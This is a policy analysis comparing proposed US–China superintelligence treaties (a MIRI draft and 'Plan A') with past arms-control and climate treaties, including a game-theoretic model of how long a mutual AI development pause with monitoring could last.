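Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to use those years to bring in nearly every other country. The two could offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose sanctions on states that refused. This is plausible, since few countries could withstand losing both American and Chinese trade. But it assumes that both powers would keep pressing other states to join, including their own friends.

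Getting the United States and China to agree is the harder part, because the design has no fallback if either refuses to start. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to a military alliance between rivals. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia, and Churchill, a lifelong anticommunist, backed the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. *The Coalition* argues that leaders would also put their rivalry aside if they thought superintelligence was as dangerous as an invasion.

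MIRI concedes that the threat from AI is neither as clear nor as external as an invading army. I think this weakens the analogy considerably, because Athens and Sparta were not competing to build the threat they faced, as the United States and China are with AI. The alliances were also short-lived. The Chinese civil war resumed soon after Japan's defeat, whereas MIRI's draft treaty might have to last for decades. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic risks, but it describes the evidence as scattered.

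Plan A appeals more to self-interest. Astral Codex Ten explains that China is behind in AI, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Beijing sees it that way. China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and may not believe that being some months behind in AI threatens its future. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal.

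The reply shows that somebody would always have a motive, but a treaty needs both governments to want it at the same time. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the terms that would attract Beijing. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft also "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI."

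There are two ways out of this. The gap could become so small that neither side was confident of winning, or both governments could come to fear superintelligence more than they feared each other. The 2026 model comparisons suggest that the first is possible. The second would be a more durable basis for a treaty, because a new breakthrough could reopen the gap. Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

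### When the two disagree

If the Council deadlocks under the MIRI draft, the limits stay where they are. Scher and colleagues count this as a strength because neither power could relax the rules alone when its companies complained. But a fixed compute limit allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. After two years of deadlock at that rate, a run at the permitted 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, which is more than twice the compute used for DeepSeek-R1.

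The restrictions on research are supposed to prevent this, and if they worked, a frozen limit would do little harm. If they only partly worked, a single veto could stop the Council from lowering the limit to compensate, and the Director-General's emergency cut would expire after thirty days. A veto could also leave the technical body without a new head or a new budget. The Council would therefore work best when the two powers were on good terms and the treaty was under the least strain.

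Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies, so there would be no council to deadlock. All of the companies would publish their research so that others could object. Kokotajlo expects this to resemble the planning between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. In one episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

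*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is what countries do without an agreement. A treaty is meant to replace some of the threats with a procedure, and governments would want that procedure in place before they gave a rival the power to switch off much of their economy. A rival could also use that power in an unrelated dispute. If China came to depend less on AI chips than the United States, for example, it might gain by destroying both sides' computing power. Nuclear deterrence is helped by radar, which can detect a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether a dangerous AI project was under way.

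The author who replied said that muddling through with full transparency would still be better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better structure. That is a fair comparison with the status quo, but it doesn't give either government a reason to accept the switch. The MIRI draft is stronger here because, although its procedure can end without a decision, both sides would know in advance which rules applied in the meantime.

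### Obligations without a vote

Other countries would have even less influence under Plan A than under the MIRI draft. Astral Codex Ten describes them as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers," who would follow the rules in exchange for data centers on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produced. The MIRI draft lets the Council invite selected members to its deliberations and show them sensitive information, but those members could not vote either.

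Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting where power already lies, and they expect other countries to join willingly once they understand the danger. A government that feared extinction might well accept a treaty run by others, because without one it would face a race that it also had no part in running.

But after a state joined, the United States and China could tighten the limits, restrict new fields of research or rewrite the treaty's structure, and a member that objected could leave only by giving up its advanced chips. A state that never joined would be denied those chips too. A middle power with its own AI industry could see the treaty more as a monopoly shared by the two countries that came closest to building superintelligence than as protection from it.

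The Council could answer that complaint by admitting more members, but each new member would have a veto. In the earlier example, adding Britain, France and Russia would reduce the chance that every member accepts a change from 81% to 59%. Majority voting would avoid the extra vetoes, but then other countries could outvote the United States or China. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, neither country would be likely to give anyone else the deciding vote.

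## Have agreements between rival powers grown into wider treaties before?

Several times, rival powers have agreed on a rule between themselves and then brought most of the world into it. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear tests in 1963 and with the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968. The United States and China did something similar with climate change between 2014 and 2016. Each treaty gained more than a hundred members, but some of the states that mattered most stayed outside or later left.

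### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In the 1950s, fallout from nuclear tests was reaching every part of the world, and public alarm pushed governments into talks. Five countries, including France, began discussing a test ban at the UN in May 1955. The negotiations lasted eight years, partly because the governments could not agree on how to verify a ban. In June 1963, President Kennedy pledged not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. The next month, American, Soviet and British negotiators met in Moscow and finished a treaty within 10 days, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

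The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union reached agreement in 1963 by leaving out underground nuclear tests, which were the hardest to verify. The treaty, reprinted in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. A member may still test underground if no radioactive debris leaves its territory. None of the three powers therefore had to admit foreign inspectors. An AI treaty built the same way would ban the release of dangerous models but leave companies free to train them in private.

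The Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect in October 1963, as soon as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it, and any other state could join. The founders offered newcomers no money or technology. Nonmembers also benefited from the reduced fallout, but a country without a nuclear program gave up almost nothing by joining. By 2018, 125 UN members had joined.

France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, and China, which followed in 1964, refused to join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and still have not. France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty's founders had promised not to help or encourage anyone else's tests, but the treaty gave them no way to stop the French and Chinese ones.

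The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric testing by the three countries that had done nearly all of it, and fallout dropped sharply. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more underground tests after 1963 than tests of every kind before then.

The founders also kept control of the treaty's text. An amendment needs a majority of members, including all three founders, and then binds every member. When other members called a conference in 1991 to extend the ban to underground tests, the United States and Britain opposed the change and it failed. The founders' control over amendments is a partial precedent for the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, although the Council could change the treaty without a majority of the members.

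### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but for about three years they disagreed over NATO. The United States was discussing a shared nuclear force with its allies, and the Soviet Union objected that this would give West Germany access to the bomb. American and Soviet negotiators began private talks in the fall of 1966. On August 24, 1967, they submitted separate but identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

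In these talks, the United States had to satisfy its allies as well as the Soviet Union. *Negotiations on Articles I and II of the NPT* (2025) calls the result a "double compromise," because Moscow compromised with an American position that was itself a compromise with NATO. The United States told its allies that the treaty would still let it keep American-controlled nuclear weapons on their territory. Soviet diplomats saw this interpretation and did not challenge it at the time, but the Soviet Union later renewed its objections. Western European governments were still defending the practice in 2026. Washington would probably face similar talks over AI, since Taiwan and several American allies host parts of the chip supply chain.

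Countries without nuclear weapons then won changes to the draft. The two powers submitted a seventh version, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that it is not diverting nuclear material to make them. In exchange, it may develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and members with the technology promise to help. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, but set no deadline.

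The founders added inducements outside the treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain sponsored a Security Council resolution promising action if anyone threatened a non-nuclear member with nuclear weapons. Many governments feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the United States offered to open its own civilian facilities to inspectors.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues find in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban also attracts members by sharing the peaceful benefits of a technology. But such benefits may not have been enough on their own to persuade states to accept nuclear inspections, which gave an international body unprecedented control. Finke thinks states accepted them because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war.

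The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could enter into force only after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other signatories had ratified it. This named-state condition, a clause that delays a treaty until particular states have ratified, allowed any of the three to hold up everyone else. The United States soon did so when the Senate adjourned without voting on the treaty after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. The treaty took effect in March 1970, 20 months after it opened for signature.

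France announced in 1968 that it would not sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but would behave as if it had. France and China joined only in 1992, 24 years after the treaty opened for signature. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

The UN's *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* lists 191 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but apart from the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes, every country with nuclear weapons today either never joined or announced that it was leaving. A superintelligence treaty would need the states most determined to build the technology, and in the nuclear case those states were the hardest to bring in.

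The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty seems to have done a great deal to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Five countries had tested them when it opened for signature, and only nine have them now. In the 1960s, officials expected that by 1985 the world's reactors would produce enough plutonium for 15 to 20 bombs a day. American security guarantees also helped by giving countries such as West Germany and Japan another reason not to build their own weapons.

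The exchange is now under strain. In May 2026, for the third review conference in a row, members failed to agree on a final document. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers worked together during the talks to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Iran and the United States also clashed. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Iran complained that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear sites under inspection. By November, members of Iran's parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

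### The Paris Agreement

On November 12, 2014, a year before the Paris climate conference, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced their countries' climate targets. The United States would cut its emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025. China would stop its carbon dioxide emissions from rising around 2030 and get about 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) said the two governments hoped to "inspire other countries" to come forward with targets.

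In its announcement with the United States, China agreed for the first time to a peak in its emissions, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET*, and the two countries together produced over a third of the world's greenhouse gases. China had no cap under Kyoto, the previous climate treaty. After the announcement, other governments could no longer refuse to act on the grounds that the two largest emitters were doing nothing.

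Negotiators of the Paris climate agreement let every country choose its own target, which made the agreement easy to join. Rich countries had also promised poorer ones $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, but they missed that deadline. They later set a new goal of $300 billion a year by 2035.

The Paris Agreement had a threshold weighted by emissions. It could enter into force only after at least 55 parties, together producing at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. The United States and China could not meet this condition alone, but if both had stayed out, the treaty would have needed states with more than four-fifths of everyone else's emissions. The White House's *U.S.-China Climate Change Cooperation Outcomes* (2016) records that the two countries deposited their ratification documents together on September 3, 2016, and called on others to follow. Enough states had joined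 by October 5 to meet the threshold, and the agreement entered into force on November 4.

Four days later, American voters elected Donald Trump, who announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. A party must wait three years before it can give notice and another year before it is out, so the withdrawal took effect only in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021. Trump started a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on January 27, 2026, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

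The long exit period kept the United States in the Paris Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, although it did not require him to pursue Obama's target. With the four months' notice that Finke recommends for an AI treaty, the United States could have left in the fall of 2017. A Senate vote might not have prevented the withdrawals either. Obama joined without one, but the Senate approved the 1992 climate convention on which the agreement is based. The United States is due to leave that convention too in February 2027, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026).

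No other country has followed the United States out of the Paris Agreement. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* page lists 194 of the convention's 198 parties as members. Besides the United States, the only non-members are Iran, Libya and Yemen, which never joined. The UN Environment Programme estimated in *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming. That is a real loss, but the other members' cuts still help limit warming.

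Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. Cheaper solar and wind power explain part of the drop, and it is hard to say how much the Paris Agreement contributed. The agreement has fallen short of its goals of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. In October 2026, governments' commitments put the world on course for 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026).

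### What the leading powers gave up

The leading powers gave up little in these treaties. The Partial Test Ban Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union keep improving their nuclear weapons through underground tests, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep those weapons. The Paris Agreement let each country set its own emissions target. A superintelligence treaty would require the United States and China to stop work in which they lead the world, and the MIRI draft would require them to stop well before they built a dangerous system.

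The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best example of an agreement between rival powers growing into a wider treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to stop making chemical weapons and to destroy most of their stocks, and the convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the weapons for all its members. Wasil and colleagues count 193 members, any of which may have to admit inspectors. But countries with nuclear arsenals did not need chemical weapons much, whereas both leading powers now treat AI as central to their economies and armed forces. The Soviet Union also secretly kept developing biological weapons after promising to give them up under the Biological Weapons Convention.

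The two nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement did not require the leading powers to open their most sensitive facilities to each other. The START treaties, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, did require this of the United States and Russia. Under the first START treaty, each side's inspectors watched some sites around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to hold a missile. The START treaties never grew to include other nuclear powers, and Russia stopped the inspections in 2022. A superintelligence treaty would have to combine inspections like START's with membership as broad as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's.

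France refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because the nuclear powers were not disarming, and non-nuclear members have complained about the same thing ever since. Nobody has superintelligence yet, so the leading powers could give up building it on the same terms as every other country, which could make a wider treaty easier to reach. The MIRI draft would lose some of that advantage by letting two countries set the limits for everyone.

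### How long the holdouts waited

Time is a more serious problem for the comparison, because a halt by the United States and China alone might gain only a couple of years.

| Treaty | From the leading powers' first shared text to entry into force | States outside |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 11 weeks | France and China, still outside |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 30 months | France and China for 24 years; India, Israel and Pakistan, still outside |
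| Paris Agreement | 24 months | Iran, Libya and Yemen, still outside; the United States for three months in 2020–21 and again since January 2026 |

A treaty between the United States and China could take effect as quickly as the test ban if it needed only their two ratifications. If it also needed other states to ratify, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did, the two countries would have to limit themselves before the treaty bound them or lose the two years spent waiting for those ratifications.

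The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty could survive decades of French and Chinese refusal because each additional member helped. Fewer countries testing in the atmosphere meant less fallout, and fewer nuclear states meant fewer ways for a nuclear war to start. But a single holdout as capable as France was in 1968 could undo a superintelligence treaty.

The United States and China would have more power over a country that refused to join than the superpowers had over France, which already had its own bomb and the industry to make more. Today's middle powers have few of the chips they would need, and would have trouble getting more if both leading powers refused to supply them. The two governments would also have a strong motive to act together, since neither would want to stop its own companies if a third country could then overtake them. Past agreements make it plausible that they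 could bring in most of the world, but no two rivals have brought in every capable state within a few years.

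## How long could a pause between the United States and China last?

If the United States and China both joined a treaty and stopped developing more capable AI, each government would have to keep deciding whether to continue the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models that decision as a game between two countries. In its main example, the pause stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Gan chose many of the numbers for illustration, so the exact date means little, but the mechanism is more general. If both countries keep adding AI chips during a pause, each has less and less time to react when the other secretly resumes development.

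### How quickly a follower catches up

In Gan's example, a follower starts six months behind a leader. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Its speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is the gap between the two, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

If the leader stops, the follower needs more than six months to catch up, because it has less left to copy as the gap narrows. In a simplified example, the gap is 100 points and the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed. The follower at first gains almost 17 points a month, only about three of them from its own research. It closes 69 points in the first six months and needs another six months to close the remaining 31.

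The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind Plan A, estimated the total of 12 months. Gan worked backward from this estimate and found that about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress would have to come from diffusion.

In a mutual pause neither side advances, so the gap between them stays the same. But Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. If the follower secretly resumed a year into the pause, it would have the same gap to close but could do research twice as fast, so it would catch up in 8.6 months. If it resumed after two years, it would need 5.7 months.

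A breakout is a resumption of banned development, whether secret or open. The time the follower needs to catch up determines the leader's response window, which is how long the leader has to act before the follower's gain becomes decisive.

### Why either side would stay

Gan scores each outcome by combining the chance of avoiding catastrophe, the value of controlling the most advanced AI, and the cost of developing it. The table shows a country's own score, which is the same for the leader and the follower.

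| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In this example, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe and a mutual pause carries 10%, so both countries prefer pausing together to racing together. But each country scores higher by advancing, whatever its rival does, so without monitoring both would race.

Monitoring helps if it reveals a breakout early enough for the other country to restart its own program. The country that cheated then ends up in a race and scores 1.0 instead of 3.2. Let C be the score for a mutual pause, T the score for a successful breakout and R the score for a race. If monitoring detects breakouts at an average rate of m per month and the response window is w months, the chance of catching one in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay as long as

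m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] ≈ 0.383.

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.0319. At that minimum, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 32%, and a country that cheated would score 2.5 on average, the same as if it complied.

Monitoring must also cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. If η is the cost to each country of one unit of monitoring, this means

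ηm ≤ C − R.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept a rate above 0.0556 (1.5/27). Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months (0.383/0.0556). The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Detection rate needed | Highest rate either side will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.0556 |
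| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.0556 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.0556 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.0556 |

At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring. Even before month 18.9, the pause isn't guaranteed, because either country will race if it expects the other to.

A government that feared extinction would probably want a detection rate above the minimum needed to deter a breakout. At that minimum, a rival that broke out anyway, perhaps because its leader misjudged the odds, would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% at the start of the pause, the two countries would need a detection rate of about 0.19, more than three times what either would pay for in the example.

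### What would change the date

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth it |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both sides do the same amount of verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth it |

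Each row changes only one thing, so Gan doesn't combine safety research with cheaper monitoring. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause itself safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. In Gan's illustration, the risk of catastrophe during cooperation falls from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the score for a mutual pause from 2.5 to 2.6.

Gan's pause ends on schedule after 36 months rather than failing at month 31.8. From month 31.8, a country that cheated would no longer have time to catch up before both sides restarted. In a longer pause with half the monitoring cost, cooperation would last until about month 37 under Gan's equation.

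As the American lead shrinks, both governments may become more willing to sign an agreement, but the agreement also becomes harder to keep. In the last row of the table, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even from six months behind. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example.

The follower in Gan's main case is also weaker than China. On its own, it can do about as much research as the leader could with 1.7% of the leader's computing power, whereas China has roughly a seventh of the United States' computing power. If China put the same share of its chips into research as the leader does, it would fall between two of Gan's other cases. In one the pause is worthwhile until month 8.0, and in the other until month 2.5. This rough comparison suggests that 19 months is optimistic for these two countries.

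The length of a pause also depends on how much danger the governments see. The agreement relies on the threat to restart development after catching a breakout. In Gan's simulation of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader who believed that would rather wait than join the race, so the threat would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would then be worthwhile until month 10.4. Something other than the threat would have to sustain the agreement for the first six months.

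If a race has a much lower chance of ending in catastrophe, 28%, cooperation is worth so little that it lasts only until month 0.1. The 19-month example lies between these cases.

Two more of Gan's assumptions affect the date. Gan assumes that a secret program by the leader would always take 12 months to become decisive. If growing computing power sped up that program too, the pause would be worthwhile only until month 12.4. Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower passes it, even though in the simulation the leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first. If only finishing first mattered, the leader would have little to fear from a follower's breakout. Gan leaves out third countries, which could catch up while the two powers watched each other.

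### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Under Plan A, the United States and China would hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, or about 60 months. None of the dates in Gan's main example comes close to that length.

The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because its chip supply would grow more slowly by then. In Gan's example, computing power quadruples every year. The AI Futures Project expects it to grow by between about 25% and 100% a year from 2034 to 2040, according to a supplement that Forethought quotes. At the middle of that range, computing power would take about three times as long to grow by the same factor, so the 19 months would become four or five years if nothing else changed.

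But under Plan A, companies would also have to publish their algorithms, and China's share of the world's computing power would rise to 20% by 2040, against 35% for the United States. Both countries would stop at the same level of capability, so either could pull ahead as soon as it cheated. How long the agreement lasts in Gan's analysis then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If six months' worth of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement is never worth keeping, but if it takes 12 months' worth, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. These figures assume Gan's faster growth in computing power, but with slower growth the agreement would still fail on the first day in the six-month case.

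Forethought is more pessimistic about how much time anyone would have to respond. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power would make a runaway process of AI improving AI about five times faster, whereas in Gan's model the same increase makes research about three times faster. By the project's figures, a process that would take a year in 2030 might take less than a day in 2040, which would be too fast for inspectors who needed a few days to confirm a violation.

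Plan A tries to deter cheating by letting each country destroy the other's new data centers. This threat may be less credible than Gan's threat to restart. If China caught the United States cheating, it could destroy the American data centers and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Destroying them would cause certain and immediate economic damage. Forethought points out that nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to trigger mutual destruction, whereas Plan A depends on a government being willing to trigger it.

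A simpler remedy would be to stop making more AI chips, since in Gan's model the response window shrinks only because computing power grows. Forethought leans toward starting that way and letting AI improve slowly through better software. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up to the scenario, acknowledges that a version built on limiting computing power would be easier to enforce. But software advances leak more easily than chips and could help a hidden project.

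The MIRI draft has the same weakness, because it lets factories keep producing AI chips. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down production or destroying existing chips, which would lengthen the time a breakout would take. They decided that the benefit didn't clearly outweigh the drawbacks if inspectors could track the chips. Gan's result is a reason to reconsider at least letting production grow. The draft's bans on designing better chips and more efficient algorithms would keep the breakout time from shrinking as quickly, but it would still shrink as factories made more chips of the same design.

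### The risk of letting inspectors in

In Gan's model, the only cost of monitoring is the resources it uses, and the financial cost may be low. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the first verification equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data center. If money were the only cost, the two countries could probably afford to monitor each other for a long time.

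Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the money spent on inspections is usually negligible and the main problem is the risk to security. Inspectors who check that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms-control deal must therefore reveal enough to show compliance, but not so much that a rival gains a dangerous military advantage. If no level of inspection does both, no deal is possible, even when it would leave both states better off.

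Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without the other country's cooperation. Most Cold War deals also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own.

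AI is harder to watch from outside than warships. A satellite can find a large data center but cannot show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The armed forces may also use the same chips. Drawing on Coe and Vaynman's argument, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a ban aimed only at superintelligence could work despite an imperfect balance between transparency and security. This is plausible if both governments think that winning the race could kill them, because they would then accept more exposure in order to avoid that outcome.

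The exposure could still be serious because the MIRI draft permits attacks as a last resort, and the list of declared sites that proves a country's compliance would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues allow less invasive monitoring at sensitive sites, such as military data centers, but those sites would be the most useful to a government planning to cheat.

Better technology could reduce the conflict between transparency and security. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group could still answer users' questions but could not exchange data with other groups fast enough to take part in a large training run. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. The report also describes a tamper-resistant processor, attached to each chip, that engineers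 could probably design and test in under two years.

Most of the other methods that Scher and Thiergart review need years of research, so inspections would be most intrusive in the first years of a pause, when the two governments had the least experience of trusting the system. Gan's response window would shrink in the meantime, and it might become too short before the better methods were ready.

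### Leaving openly

A government that no longer wanted the pause could withdraw instead of cheating. The MIRI draft has no end date, and it lets a member leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. The member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either place its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or make them permanently unusable. Other members could still use force against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

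Scher and colleagues chose a one-year notice period so that inspectors would have time to certify that the departing state could not build dangerous AI, which would give the others less reason to attack it. They also fear that one departure would lead to others. The surrender of equipment goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the same wording about extraordinary events, requires only 90 days' notice.

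Finke recommends that members be able to withdraw on only four months' notice, so that they would not be stuck in the treaty while a nonmember built a data center and overtook them. If no such nonmember existed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, partly because of the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Members of that treaty had to wait more than a decade before they could give notice, and then another two years before they could leave.

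Finke also assumes that neither great power could switch off the other's chips, so little besides reputation would keep either in the treaty. A state is more likely to violate a treaty it finds too confining, which counts against the MIRI terms for the two leading powers. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, and it is hard to imagine an American president dismantling that to exercise a right to leave. A government that wanted to race would do better to cheat or ignore the clause. Scher and colleagues admit that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice, and note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program. They suggest mutual off-switches, like those in Plan A, as one way to make leaving harder.

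In Gan's terms, four months' notice would lead to an open race, with both sides starting together. Each country scores 1.0 in a race and 2.5 in a mutual pause, before subtracting the burden of monitoring, so neither would leave while the pause still scored higher after that subtraction. If it no longer did, leaving openly would be safer for the other side than breaking out in secret. Surrendering chips makes more sense for smaller members, which the United States and China could together force to comply.

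Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years unless its members agreed on conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two more years. In Gan's example, five years is far too long to wait for a review. If the two countries instead renewed the pause every six months, a follower that cheated could not catch up before the next scheduled restart until around month 23, when it would need less than six months to do so. However, Gan does not model repeated renewals, and a government that expected its rival to renew could count on having more time. Finke also warns that AI companies that expected the limits to lapse would use the time to prepare. With a deadline every six months, they might prepare continuously.

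## Can limits begin with one country's restraint instead of a treaty?

The United States and China may never want a treaty at the same time, but either could limit its own AI companies first and see whether the other follows. This approach, called reciprocal restraint, needs no shared text or ratification, so the first step could come quickly. However, the state that takes it has no promise that its rival will follow.

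The psychologist Charles Osgood worked out the method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. A government using GRIT says publicly that it wants to reduce tension, announces a particular step with a date, and invites its rival to take one of its own. It then carries out the step on time, even if the rival has promised nothing. The step must be small enough to leave the country safe if the rival does nothing, and the rival must be able to verify it.

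If the rival reciprocates, the government's next step can be larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government responds only firmly enough to undo the gain and can try again later. It keeps its nuclear weapons and other means of retaliation throughout.

Osgood saw the arms race as a spiral in which each side took the other's weapons as proof of hostile intentions, and he wanted to reverse it. He expected the rival to suspect a trick at first, so he thought the government should keep taking small steps for a while even if the rival did not respond. That is difficult with AI because the country going first might have a lead of only a few months.

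### Four attempts between Washington and Moscow

The Soviet Union announced in March 1958, just after finishing a large series of nuclear tests, that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain went ahead with their own tests, so the Soviet Union resumed that fall. Meanwhile President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a test ban would open in Geneva. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three countries tested again for almost three years, although they had signed no agreement.

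The moratorium collapsed on September 1, 1961, when the Soviet Union exploded a nuclear bomb two days after announcing that it would resume testing. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons. The United States began testing underground within two weeks but took until the following April to start a large series of atmospheric tests.

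Other countries could easily monitor the moratorium because a large atmospheric test was detectable from far away, but they could not easily monitor preparations for one. Nikita Khrushchev had told his weapons scientists in July to get ready, while his diplomats were still negotiating. An AI company could similarly buy chips and prepare data for a large training run without breaking a promise not to start one.

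Kennedy's pledge, in a speech on June 10, 1963, not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests was a much smaller step. The United States had finished its latest atmospheric series seven months earlier, so it gave up little at first. Soviet newspapers printed the whole speech, and Moscow stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni traced the exchange of concessions that followed. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to UN observers in Yemen, the United States dropped its objection to the full status of Hungary's delegation at the UN, and Khrushchev said he would stop building strategic bombers. The two governments agreed on a hotline in June and on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in July.

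This is the best historical example of GRIT working, but other factors could also explain the outcome. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments eight months before Kennedy's speech, and negotiators had been discussing a test ban for years. The speech may have mattered mainly because a treaty was already within reach.

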